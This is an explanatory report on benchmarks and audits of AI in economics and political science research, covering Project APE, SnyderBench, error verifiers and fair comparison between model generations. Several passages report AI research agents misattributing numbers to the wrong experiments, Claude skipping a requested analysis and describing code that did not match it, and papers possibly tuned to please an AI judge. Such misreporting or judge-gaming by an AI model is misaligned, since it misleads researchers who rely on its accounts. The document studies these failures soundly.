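Schwartz and colleagues also report speedups, which are easier to interpret because they can be timed. In 496 articles, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some of the gains came from standard programming techniques and others from better algorithms. The workflow also proposed extensions to 923 articles, but whether these would interest an economist is a matter of judgement.

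### Why 37% and 93.4% can't be subtracted

ChatGPT-led teams reproduced 37% of their studies in 2024, and Claude Code answered 93.4% of SocSci-Repro-Bench's questions in 2026. Many things besides the model changed between these two results, so the difference of 56 percentage points doesn't measure how much AI improved.

| | AI-led teams, 2024 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a success | A team reproduces the selected results of a study | The agent answers one question |
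| Model | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | A chatbot with uploaded files and built-in Python | An agent that can install software and run the original code |
| Human role | People pass files and messages back and forth but may not examine the study | None during the run |
| Papers | 12 studies, including economics | 54 papers, none from economics |
| Selection | Organisers had reproduced the chosen results with small changes | Results matched in three test runs, or the data were missing |
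| Time limit | Seven hours | No seven-hour limit |

The size of the apparent gain also depends on which 2026 figure is used. Scoring by whole paper is closer to what the teams had to do. Claude Code scored 78.0% on that measure, which reduces the difference to 41 points. Codex scored 35.8%, so AI would appear to have got slightly worse since 2024. Even whole-paper scoring isn't equivalent to a team's task, because each benchmark paper requires between two and seven correct answers.

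Scores can easily change by 10 or 20 points even when the model stays the same. A longer prompt raised Codex's score by 15 points, and moving GPT-5.4 from one scaffold to another changed its accuracy on signs by 16 points. The rules of the Replication Games may have hurt the AI-led teams even more, because people who could have fixed a bug in a minute were not supposed to read the code.

The best result reported on REPRO-Bench, a benchmark of 112 papers mostly from economics journals, is 36.6%, almost the same as the AI-led teams' 37%. The similarity is misleading because agents on REPRO-Bench rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well a study reproduces, which is a different task from reproducing it.

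AI has almost certainly become better at reproducing studies since 2024. The best-controlled evidence comes from the hardest version of CORE-Bench, where testers ran several models in the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% and the later Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. This 15.5-point gain is more informative than the 56-point difference, although CORE-Bench also includes computer science and medicine. Testers could make a paired comparison in economics by giving GPT-4o and a current model the 12 Replication Games studies, with the same scaffold, prompt and time limit.

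## Project APE: whole papers written by AI and ranked by AI

Unlike a reproduction, a new paper has no published numbers to check against, so testers have to judge it as a referee would or search it for mistakes. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, does both. Between January and April 2026, its AI agents wrote 1,000 papers about the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and regulations. A language-model judge ranks them against each other and against human papers from leading journals, and an AI verifier has searched them for errors.

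APE releases all its papers, including intermediate versions and failures, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026). Readers therefore know how many attempts there were, which they don't know for Furman's AI-written papers.

### From a policy change to a manuscript

According to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's methodology, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, does most of the work. It first looks for a policy change that affected some people or places but not others. For example, if several American states began requiring employers to state the salary in job adverts, Claude Code might propose measuring the effect on wages. Other models would help rank this idea against its other proposals.

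Claude Code then downloads wage data from a public source, writes and runs the analysis in R, and drafts the paper. If the data are unavailable, it is instructed to switch to another question instead of making data up. Other models review the design, any theory, the tables and figures, and the prose, and then write referee reports, which Claude Code uses to revise the paper. In all, 11 models from seven companies assist Claude Code.

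The agents also save a timestamped research plan before the analysis, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab*. This makes it harder to change the question to suit the results, although a timestamp can't show whether the agent had already looked at the data. A catalogue entry also called *Project APE* reports that the lab warns against using the papers for policy.

### How the tournament ranks papers

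In each match, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, compares two papers without being told which is AI-generated. APE tells it to reward novel questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, even if the paper finds no effect, and to penalise weak designs and failed placebo tests. A placebo test looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. APE swaps the order of the papers because language-model judges can favour a paper for its position. APE chose a Google model because Claude might prefer its own writing.

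APE turns the match results into a ranking with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. TrueSkill gives each paper an estimated quality, *μ*, and an uncertainty, *σ*, and APE ranks the papers by

*μ* − 3*σ*.

Suppose one paper has an estimated quality of 30 and an uncertainty of 1, while another has 33 and 4. The first scores 27 (30 − 3 × 1) and the second scores 21 (33 − 3 × 4), so the first ranks higher despite its lower estimated quality. Subtracting the uncertainty stops a paper from reaching the top through a few lucky wins. If the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution, the chance that a paper's true quality is below its score is about 1 in 740.

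Under this rule, a paper can also rise in the ranking just by playing more matches. If its estimated quality stays at 25 while its uncertainty falls from 3 to 1.5, its score rises from 16 to 20.5. In April 2026, the tournament ran about 50 matches a day for more than 1,000 papers, so each paper played about once every ten days on average.

### What a gap of 480 points means

APE also reports Elo scores. Zampa collected both scores on 13 April 2026, leaving out the AI papers that had not yet played.

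| | Papers | Mean Elo score | Mean *μ* − 3*σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 41 | 1743 | 27.8 |
| AI papers | 981 | 1263 | 12.3 |

The probability that a paper with a lead of *D* Elo points wins a match is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

The human papers lead by 480 points on average, which gives 1/(1 + 10^(−1.2)), or about 94%.

However, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers won only 82.9% of actual matches. The two figures come from slightly different sets of papers, but they could differ even if the papers were the same. Suppose half the AI papers score 1563 and the other half 963, which also averages 1263. A human paper with a score of 1743 would beat the stronger half 74% of the time and the weaker half 99% of the time. The average is 86%, which is lower than the win probability calculated from the average gap. Human papers will also win less often if they mostly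 face strong AI papers.

Neither figure shows how often APE would lose to a typical economist. The human papers come from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, which reject most submissions and require revisions to the rest. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers for a fairer comparison. The AI papers also date from early 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger models.

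### Severe errors in 842 papers

In November 2026, *The Economist* reported, in a passage that Cowen quotes, that the AI verifier had found errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The magazine says that severe errors include those that invalidate a paper's headline result, but the passage doesn't define "severe" further, so some of the 842 papers may still have correct main conclusions.

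In the project's own research note, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott explain how they test such verifiers. They wrote a codebook of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured recall, the share of known errors that each verifier finds. Suppose a paper says it used panel data from the US Census Bureau and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a *p*-value of 0.02. A good verifier should catch any of these statements that are false. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that CRED covers every kind of error.

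The 99% recall of Codex 5.6 Sol, the best verifier in the note, applies only to papers with one error. Recall falls when a paper has more than one error, and many APE papers probably do, so the audit may have missed some. The verifiers' confidence scores are also too unreliable to show when a person needs to check the result.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, the share of reported errors that are genuine, by having a human expert judge the findings. They tested precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so that precision figure can't simply be paired with the newer model's 99% recall.

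False alarms alone are unlikely to explain why APE's verifier reported severe errors in 842 papers. In *To Err Is Human*, experts rejected about one in six of the mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers. If APE's verifier were wrong equally often and had reported only one severe error per paper, about 700 of the 842 papers would really have a severe error. With two independent reports per paper, about 818 would.

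EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a test of nine research agents in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers (84%) had integrity defects. The share matches APE's, but an integrity defect differs from a severe error in CRED.

Verifiers have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers, and no model found more than about 21% of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, November 2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

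Litvak's best result is well below the 99% in Zurich. The two tests used different fields and kinds of errors, and Litvak's papers contained an average of ten planted errors instead of one. A verifier with 99% recall on CRED's single-error papers could therefore miss many errors in a typical APE paper, especially omitted information.

### One human paper in ten

For a comparison with human work, *The Economist* used the 100 papers from the top five economics journals that it had checked with Refine. About one in ten had a grave error. Refine chose the papers at random from those the journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a human reviewer then checked them for serious errors.

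*The Economist* says that the two exercises are not directly comparable, so their results do not establish that AI papers are eight times as likely as human ones to have a serious error. The exercises used different verifiers, and "grave" may be a stricter standard than "severe". The human review also affects the measured error rate. If AI models flag a serious error in 60 of 100 papers and a person confirms only ten of those errors, the rate is 60% without the human review and 10% with it.

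The samples were also selected differently. Refine's sample had already passed peer review at journals that accept few submissions, while APE's 1,000 papers include the weak ones. A human sample that included rejected papers would probably have more errors.

Other AI audits of human papers have produced much higher rates than Refine's. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) quotes one that examined 138 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper independently, and a third AI agent tried to refute every problem they reported. The agents concluded that 69% of the papers had at least one major error, meaning one that materially changes a core number. The quoted method doesn't mention a human check, so these are unconfirmed allegations by AI models.

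| Papers | Who checked | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by APE | An AI verifier | A severe error | 84% |
| 100 accepted by top-five journals | AI models, then a human reviewer | A grave error | About 10% |
| 138 by Saez and Zucman | Two AI auditors and an AI adjudicator | A change to a core number | 69% |
| 4,452 from five economics journals (Schwartz and colleagues) | An AI workflow | Any discrepancy with the published numbers | 78% |

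The rate for human papers therefore ranges from 10% to 78%, depending on the papers, the checker and the definition of an error. A checker that reports more issues per paper doesn't necessarily find serious errors in more papers. The Saez–Zucman audit classified far more papers as having a serious error than Refine did, although it reported about 15 issues per paper and Refine about 42.

Serious errors are probably more common in APE's papers than in top-journal papers, since 84% is much higher than 10%, but the size of the difference is unknown. To measure it, someone could run APE's verifier on the human papers in the tournament and have experts check a sample of the verifier's findings from both groups, without telling them who wrote the papers.

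### Are the ideas worse than the execution?

Li scored ideas and execution separately for 912 APE papers and 41 human papers to find out why the human ones do better.

A language model summarised each paper's question, method and intended contribution in 120 to 150 words, without the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then scored the idea by estimating the probability that it belonged in the highest of four tiers, roughly the level of the top five journals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored execution by reading the full paper and rating six aspects of it from 1 to 5.

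| | AI papers | Human papers | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas (average probability of the top tier) | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution (average score out of 5) | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |

The standardised gap, called Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Li attributes 71% of the overall quality gap to ideas because 2.23/(2.23 + 0.90) is about 71%.

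This percentage is less informative than it sounds, because Cohen's *d* depends on how precisely each quality is measured. If half the variance in the execution scores is random error by Gemini, a more consistent judge scoring the same papers would find the same difference between the averages but less spread. The execution gap would rise from 0.90 to 1.27, and the share attributed to ideas would fall to 64%.

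A paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22), so the 71% also doesn't mean that ideas explain 71% of the human papers' victories. Execution seems to matter more than ideas in the tournament, but Gemini judged both the tournament and Li's test of execution, so its biases may account for some of the stronger correlation.

The test of ideas may also favour the human papers. The models were trained to predict which tier of journal would publish an idea, and Li's human papers were included because good journals had published them. Most of the training was on management research, not economics. The training data may also have included working-paper versions of some of the human papers.

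There is still good reason to think that APE's ideas are narrow. Li found that 74% of its papers use difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers, which make more use of instruments and randomised trials. But some of the gap may come from the assignment rather than the models. APE looks for policy changes that it can study with public data, and difference-in-differences suits such questions, so economists with the same assignment would probably use it more often too.

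Within execution, AI and human papers scored almost the same on robustness checks (3.91 and 3.98). The largest gap was in explaining why an effect occurs and where else it might apply (3.32 and 4.20), followed by data quality (4.03 and 4.85). APE can't negotiate access to confidential tax records or run a survey, so better data would require a different project as well as a better model.

Only seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. For comparison, about 25% of human papers would beat it on both if the two measures were unrelated, because half beat the median on each.

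### Better scores in crowded fields

Zampa asked whether AI papers do better on topics that economists have already studied a great deal. A language model turned the abstracts of the APE tournament's papers, and about 1.67 million other economics abstracts published since 2000, into lists of numbers, so that similar abstracts have similar lists. For each tournament paper, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

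support = average of exp((*s* − 1)/0.10),

where *s* is the similarity between the paper and each of the 100 abstracts. An identical abstract, with a similarity of 1, adds 1 to the sum behind this average. An abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37, and one with 0.7 adds only 0.05. A paper on the minimum wage would probably get a high score because many similar papers exist.

Zampa then compared this measure with the papers' Elo scores, allowing for the number of matches each paper had played and how many of them were against AI papers.

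| | Change in Elo when support rises by one standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | +45 | 7 to 83 |
| Human papers | +11 | −34 to 56 |

A 45-point lead gives a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The effect is small compared with the 480-point gap between human and AI papers. It also depends on how heavily the measure weights the closest abstracts, and ranges from 33 to 95 points across the versions Zampa tried.

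One explanation is that models write better papers when their training data contain many similar ones. Another is that the judge, Gemini, also a language model, gives higher scores to papers on topics common in its training data. Zampa used the tournament's scores, so any such bias would affect the results.

Zampa leans towards the first explanation, since a judge that favoured familiar topics should also favour human papers about them, and the human papers show no clear effect. But 41 papers are too few to rule out an effect. The confidence interval for human papers includes 45, so the effect could be just as large for them as for AI papers. *The Economist* therefore overstates the finding when it says that humans "performed at the same level regardless of the size of the literature".

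A direct test of the difference gives mixed results. The estimated effect of support on Elo scores is 71.5 points larger for AI papers, but the interval runs from −35 to 178. The effect on *μ* − 3*σ* is also larger for AI papers, and the interval excludes zero. The human papers had also met similar standards at the journals, which leaves less variation in quality for their topics to explain. Having economists grade a sample of the AI papers would better separate the two explanations.

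### What the judge can miss

A judge that reads only the finished paper can't catch mistakes that don't show in it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI research and peer review, describes an audit of AI-written papers, some of which had hidden methodological failures. Auditing the manuscripts alone was 53.7% accurate, little better than guessing on a balanced set of papers. Access to the files from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5%.

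The survey also reports that changing a paper's rhetoric without changing its content can alter an AI reviewer's score. In another experiment, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to deceive them. APE's agents presumably aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they revise each paper in response to comments from other language models, which could make the papers more appealing to a language-model judge without making them more accurate.

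APE tries to limit the problem with separate checks that scan the code for fabricated data and test whether the results replicate. Papers that fail get extra losses in the tournament. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attributed to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only tested whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would accept almost all of them.

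*FARS* (2026), which covers another automated research system, combined human experts' reviews of the system's papers with an audit of the underlying files. It did not rely on AI reviewers alone because current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect fabricated content or methods that differ from the code.

APE's audit could show whether the tournament judge notices severe errors. If the judge does, the 158 papers in which the verifier found no severe errors should rank higher than the other 842. If they don't rank higher, a high rank is little reason to believe a paper's result.

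### What happens if the judge changes

APE's ranking comes from a single judge, and nobody appears to have published a version of the tournament with a different one. *Beyond fabrication* gives some idea of how a different judge might affect the results. It had a second judge assess a sample of papers, and the companies behind the agents came out in the same order, but twice as many papers passed.

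Li's two idea models show the same pattern in economics. They assessed the same summaries of the same papers.

| Model | Average probability of the top tier, AI papers | Average probability of the top tier, human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano-econ | 30.9% | 60.5% | 29.6 points |
| Econ-30B | 2.1% | 33.8% | 31.7 points |

Both models score the human ideas higher, by about the same number of points. But human ideas are twice as likely to belong in the top tier according to the first model's scores, and 16 times as likely according to the second's. An estimate of how many AI papers are good enough for a top journal therefore depends heavily on the judge.

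An Elo gap depends on how consistent the judge is as well as on how much better the human papers are, so it can change even if a new judge has the same standards. Suppose another judge agrees with Gemini about quality but picks the winner at random in one match out of five. Papers that won 94% of their matches under Gemini would win about 85%, and their lead would shrink from 480 points to about 305.

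The human papers' lead is so large that it would probably hold under most judges. The order among the AI papers is less certain, because many have similar scores and a small change in how the judge scores papers could reverse their places. Replacing Gemini with economists wouldn't produce a definitive ranking either, because human graders also disagree.

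## SnyderBench: study designs and research questions from 19 models

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well models propose studies, an earlier stage of research than the finished papers judged in Project APE. People as well as language models graded the proposals. For this test, called SnyderBench, Hall and Myers gave the same assignment to 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Readers can therefore compare several model generations on one measure, which Cowen's reviews of o1, o3 and GPT-5 don't allow.

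Hall and Myers asked each of the 19 models to propose 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics, each with an important question and a design that could credibly answer it. They also gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, as examples of good taste. Just over 260 of the 285 attempts produced a usable proposal. If most of the failures came from older models, excluding the failures makes those models look slightly better than they were.

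The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. They saw one proposal by a model next to one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which, and answered two questions:

- Which design would more convincingly answer its own research question?
- If nobody knew the answers yet, which study would add more to our understanding of something that matters in American politics?

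The second question needs that assumption because many of Snyder's papers are decades old. (Hall and Myers write at one point that graders assumed the answers *were* known, presumably a slip.)

### Political questions, economists' tools

Political economy belongs to both economics and political science. *James M. Snyder Jr*, a profile that maps the causal claims in his papers, lists MIT's economics department among his affiliations and includes articles in economics journals, such as one on why there is so little money in American politics. Hall and Myers describe their part of the field as using the tools of economics to study political processes.

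In a typical paper from 2020, Hall and three colleagues asked whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps the Democrats. Counties in California, Utah and Washington made this change in different years, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare counties that had switched with counties that hadn't yet. Economists use the same method to study the minimum wage.

A cruder design would compare states that mail ballots with states that don't, but these states differ in many other ways. Older models in SnyderBench tended to propose comparisons like this. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. For example, a party is about equally popular in a district it wins by 50 votes and one it loses by 50 votes, so a researcher can compare them to see how holding the seat affects the party at the next election.

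SnyderBench's results on study designs should carry over fairly well to applied microeconomics, which uses the same methods, but less well to economic theory. Its results on research questions are harder to transfer, since labour economists and political scientists differ on which questions are important.

### Ahead on design, behind on questions

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in 9% of comparisons, and almost every model released before 2026 lost more often than it won. Almost all the models released from January 2026 onwards won more than half. Even the newest models mostly won less than half of the comparisons on the value of the question, and graders found their questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

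Hall and Myers write that a switch seemed to flip in 2026. Part of that impression may come from measuring progress by win rate. On the Elo scale that Project APE uses, a 9% win rate is a deficit of 400 points. If each new model gained 100 points, the win rate would go from 9% to 15%, 24%, 36%, 50% and then 64%. The steps grow from 6 percentage points to 14, even though each Elo gain is the same. But some of the jump is probably real, because the older models stayed behind for nearly two years before almost all the new ones moved ahead, and the new ones also proposed a different kind of design.

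*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar lead for AI in designing machine-learning experiments. The tested model plans the experiments, and a separate agent, the same for every model, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the best human expert's score with 57% less computing (confidence interval 13% to 77%). A plan that only sounds convincing could win in SnyderBench, but it gains nothing in *TasteVal* because the agent runs the experiments.

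TasteVal also shows that the apparent speed of progress depends on the measure. Leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by how much computing they save, but about every 14.6 months, with no sudden acceleration, when measured by their final scores. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether models would pick a good one.

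In SnyderBench the model picks both the question and the design, and its success at design may partly explain its failure to choose important questions. Some places decide the order of candidates on the ballot by lottery, so it is easy to design a convincing study of whether the first candidate listed gets more votes. A convincing study of polarisation is much harder to design because no lottery decides which countries become polarised. A model that starts from a natural experiment and then asks whatever it can answer would tend to score well on design and poorly on importance. Testers could check this by giving models some of Snyder's questions and asking only for a design.

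### How much 15 proposals can show

A win rate based on 15 proposals is imprecise. If a model wins 60% of the time and each proposal counts once, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 15) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. The result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 80%, so a model at 60% has not clearly beaten Snyder.

Collecting more grades for the same proposals may not reduce the standard error much. Suppose graders compare each of the 15 proposals with 20 of Snyder's papers, which makes 300 comparisons. If these were independent, the standard error would be just under 3 points. But if the proposals varied so much in quality that each one won or lost all 20 of its comparisons, the standard error would be about 13 points, the same as with one comparison per proposal. The actual figure lies between these two, depending on how much a model's proposals vary in quality.

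Comparing two models is even harder because, with 15 proposals each, the difference between win rates of 60% and 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Each model would need about 190 proposals for a gap of that size to reach the usual 5% significance level. Small differences among the newest models are therefore weak evidence of which one designs better studies.

The evidence for a change since GPT-4 is much stronger. The rise from 9% to 60% is about three and a half times its standard error, even if each proposal counts only once. Almost all the 2026 models also scored above 50%, although these results are not fully independent because all the models were measured against Snyder's papers.

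### New proposals against old papers

Hall and Myers conclude that recent models propose better designs than "what the very top expert in the field has been developing", but the models beat only condensed versions of Snyder's published work, some of it decades old. Political scientists have since moved from designs that depend on strong statistical assumptions towards natural experiments. A model trained on recent research may beat an older paper just by applying the standards of 2026. Snyder can apply those standards now too, and Hall and Myers say they would love to test the models against his unpublished ideas.

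Condensing a paper also removes some of its strengths, because a short summary can't hold all the checks that a published study may use to rule out other explanations. Researchers did carry out the published study, while the model's proposal may depend on records that don't exist or on a rule that officials ignored. Graders who read only the two proposals would have trouble spotting such problems.

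The models also read 22 summaries of Snyder's work, which showed them the kind of research they were competing with. Their training data probably include many published designs by Snyder and others, so a model could present an existing natural experiment as its own idea. Graders had to assume that nobody knew the answers, so they had little reason to penalise a proposal for repeating an old study, even though such repetition would matter a great deal to an economist looking for a new project.

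Hall, Snyder's former student and frequent co-author, deliberately chose human graders who didn't know Snyder's work well, so they were less likely to recognise his papers. The language models used as graders may well have been trained on those papers, so their comparisons were less strictly blind.

### Graders who disagree about questions

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. This seems at first to contradict the finding that Snyder's questions were substantially more valuable. If every grader had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the comparisons, not fewer.

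Both findings can be true. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 65 of 100 pairs, but one grader's choice in a pair tells us nothing about the other's. They will agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54.5%, of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is zero here because the graders agree exactly as often as they would by chance. The model still loses 65% of its comparisons. The graders generally favor Snyder but don't agree on which of the model's questions are exceptions.

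A shared leaning is weaker evidence than agreement about particular questions. If one grader prefers Snyder's question 80% of the time and another 50%, the average depends on whom Hall and Myers recruited. The leaning could also come from a familiar topic or a style that sounds like published research, rather than from importance. Even if the language models agreed with one another more than the people did, that wouldn't show they were judging importance, because they may share a bias, as Project APE's judge might.

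Disagreement among graders can also make progress hard to detect. Suppose graders identify the better question only 60% of the time. A model whose questions were better than Snyder's in every pair would win 60% of comparisons, and a model whose questions were all worse would win 40%. With 15 proposals each, this 20-point gap between the best and worst possible models would be barely larger than its standard error. New models could therefore get much better at choosing questions without a clear change in their SnyderBench results. Better designs would show up clearly if graders agree more about design. The contrast between designs and questions may therefore partly reflect how well graders can judge each.

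Hall and Myers suggest that models may not have learned what makes political research important, or that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in their field. They also raise the possibility that people value a question because a human asked it. This explanation fits the experiment poorly, because the graders didn't know which questions came from a human, though they might have guessed.

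Expert disagreement about research ideas can be reduced. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues say both steps were important for reaching high agreement, and they estimate that people agree with the labels on the final 92 pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, about two standard errors above guessing.

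The same procedure could show whether political scientists disagree because they read the proposals hastily or because they want different things from research. But keeping only confident judgements would remove close calls, which are common when choosing between several promising questions. Discussion can also produce agreement because one grader is more persuasive. Still, if experts couldn't agree after discussion, a low win rate on research questions would mainly show that the models had failed to please a particular group of graders.

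### Hall's verdict in January

On 3 January 2026, ten months before SnyderBench, Hall released an update of the vote-by-mail study. Claude Code had produced the update in under an hour for about $10. On the basis of this single paper, Hall wrote that AI was coming for the empirical social sciences "like a freight train", and Brookings' *The train has left the station* quoted the phrase in agreement.

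Hall supplied the original paper, its data and its code. The ordinary chat version of Claude wrote a detailed plan, and Claude Code followed it one stage at a time. During the run, Hall mainly told Claude Code to continue. The question and the main design came from the 2020 paper, so the exercise mostly tested execution.

This expert report came with an audit, which few do. Graham Straus, a PhD candidate at UCLA who had not worked on the project, collected the new data without AI and checked Claude's work. Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that Claude reproduced the original estimates exactly. Claude got the adoption date right for 29 of 30 California counties, and Straus had at first made the same mistake about the other one. For elections they both covered, their figures had a correlation above 0.999.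 But Claude missed the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington.

| Effect of universal voting by mail, in percentage points | Original paper | Claude's update | Straus's update | Straus's update, counting all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Claude's data errors made little difference, moving the vote-share estimate by only 0.1 points when the standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points. A change in California law mattered more, because from 2020 the state mailed every voter a ballot, even in counties that hadn't joined the programme the original study used to date the switch to universal voting by mail. Claude still dated the switch by the programme and didn't mention the law. Counting every California county as switched by 2020 raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 points.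 It also means that all counties in the three states have universal voting by mail from then on, so the newer elections lack the comparison on which the design depends.

Claude did its worst work on new analyses. It skipped a requested comparison of effects before and after 2018, and its description of another analysis didn't match the code. Straus and Hall judged these errors significantly more severe than those in the update.

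Hall was also more cautious than the freight-train remark suggests. In *The 100x Research Institution*, he asked whether he could automate himself and answered "not yet, and maybe not ever in the ways that matter most". He also worried that AI would encourage unimportant research because such research is easy to verify. In February he told Grossmann that AI wasn't very good at coming up with ideas for papers but was very good at carrying them out (Grossmann, *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, 2026). He agreed with Gans's disappointing conclusions about AI-led research. By April he had seen Claude make "a whole bunch more" mistakes, but he thought the case for using AI tools was overwhelming (advice excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research*, 2026).

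SnyderBench supports Hall's low opinion of the models' ideas, as far as its graders can measure them. He had told Grossmann that researchers should supply the empirical strategy themselves, but by November he was reporting that models' designs beat Snyder's. He had formed the earlier view using Claude Opus 4.5, and almost every model from before 2026 did lose to Snyder on design.

But Hall's February complaint was also about details, such as how to code an outcome or word a survey question, which a short proposal may leave out. The California law is another detail of this kind. A proposal to compare counties with and without universal voting by mail in 2022 might look excellent to a grader who didn't know that every county had it. To find out how often the winning designs have flaws like this, someone would have to try carrying out a random sample of them, which could be slow, since Straus's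 audit of one paper took several days.

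## Telling a real gain between model generations from a change in the test

Every model in SnyderBench got the same assignment, so the results can show a trend. Most comparisons between model generations are less controlled. An economist may try a new model today and compare it with what they remember of the old one from the spring, or a company may publish two scores side by side. In such comparisons, the model is rarely the only thing that has changed.

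### Six things to hold fixed

A fair comparison keeps these the same for both models:

- the tasks, including their exact wording and the scoring rule
- the scaffold
- the time and token budget, which depends partly on reasoning effort
- access to web search
- the judge
- the user's skill

A model's score can depend more on the scaffold, the software around the model, than on the model itself. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a setup the foundation calls a Provider Adapter. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard scaffold would credit the new model with up to 37 points that came from the change in scaffold.

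Testers often upgrade the scaffold and the model together. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, the best agent at first completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but with stronger scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round, which is a better baseline than 2.5% for measuring Fable's gain.

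Budgets differ just as widely. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to get the top score on Artificial Analysis's general index, and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. A tester can give both models the same budget or run each at the setting an economist would pay for. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a score from runs averaging 45 minutes doesn't show what the model can do in five minutes.

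Web search lets a model look up the answers to a published test. Switching it off for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, because the newer model usually has a later knowledge cutoff and may have trained on the test. This is now a risk with Toda's four papers.

Switching judges between generations could easily change scores by more than a real gain would. Li's two idea models put the same AI papers' average chance of belonging in the top tier at 31% and 2%. The user's skill is the hardest of the six to hold fixed because people learn. The simplest solution is for one person to run both models in the same week, with prompts written beforehand.

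Even a model's name may not identify exactly what was tested. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that when Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5, it scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about ten points lower than in June. Anthropic had added a cybersecurity filter that also catches some harmless coding requests and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed. A record of any test should include the date, because an economist who noted only "Fable 5" could get worse code in July and not know why.

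### Seventy tasks against 78

Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same 100 tasks. The old model solves 70 and the new one solves 78. The usual formula for two separate samples gives the 8-point gain a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.062.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20. An economist might conclude that the test is too imprecise to show which model is better.

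The task-by-task results contain more information.

| | New model solves it | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves it | 68 | 2 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 20 |

The new model solved ten tasks that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one solved. The standard error for paired results is

√(10 + 2 − (10 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.034,

which gives a margin of about 7 points and a range from 1 to 15.

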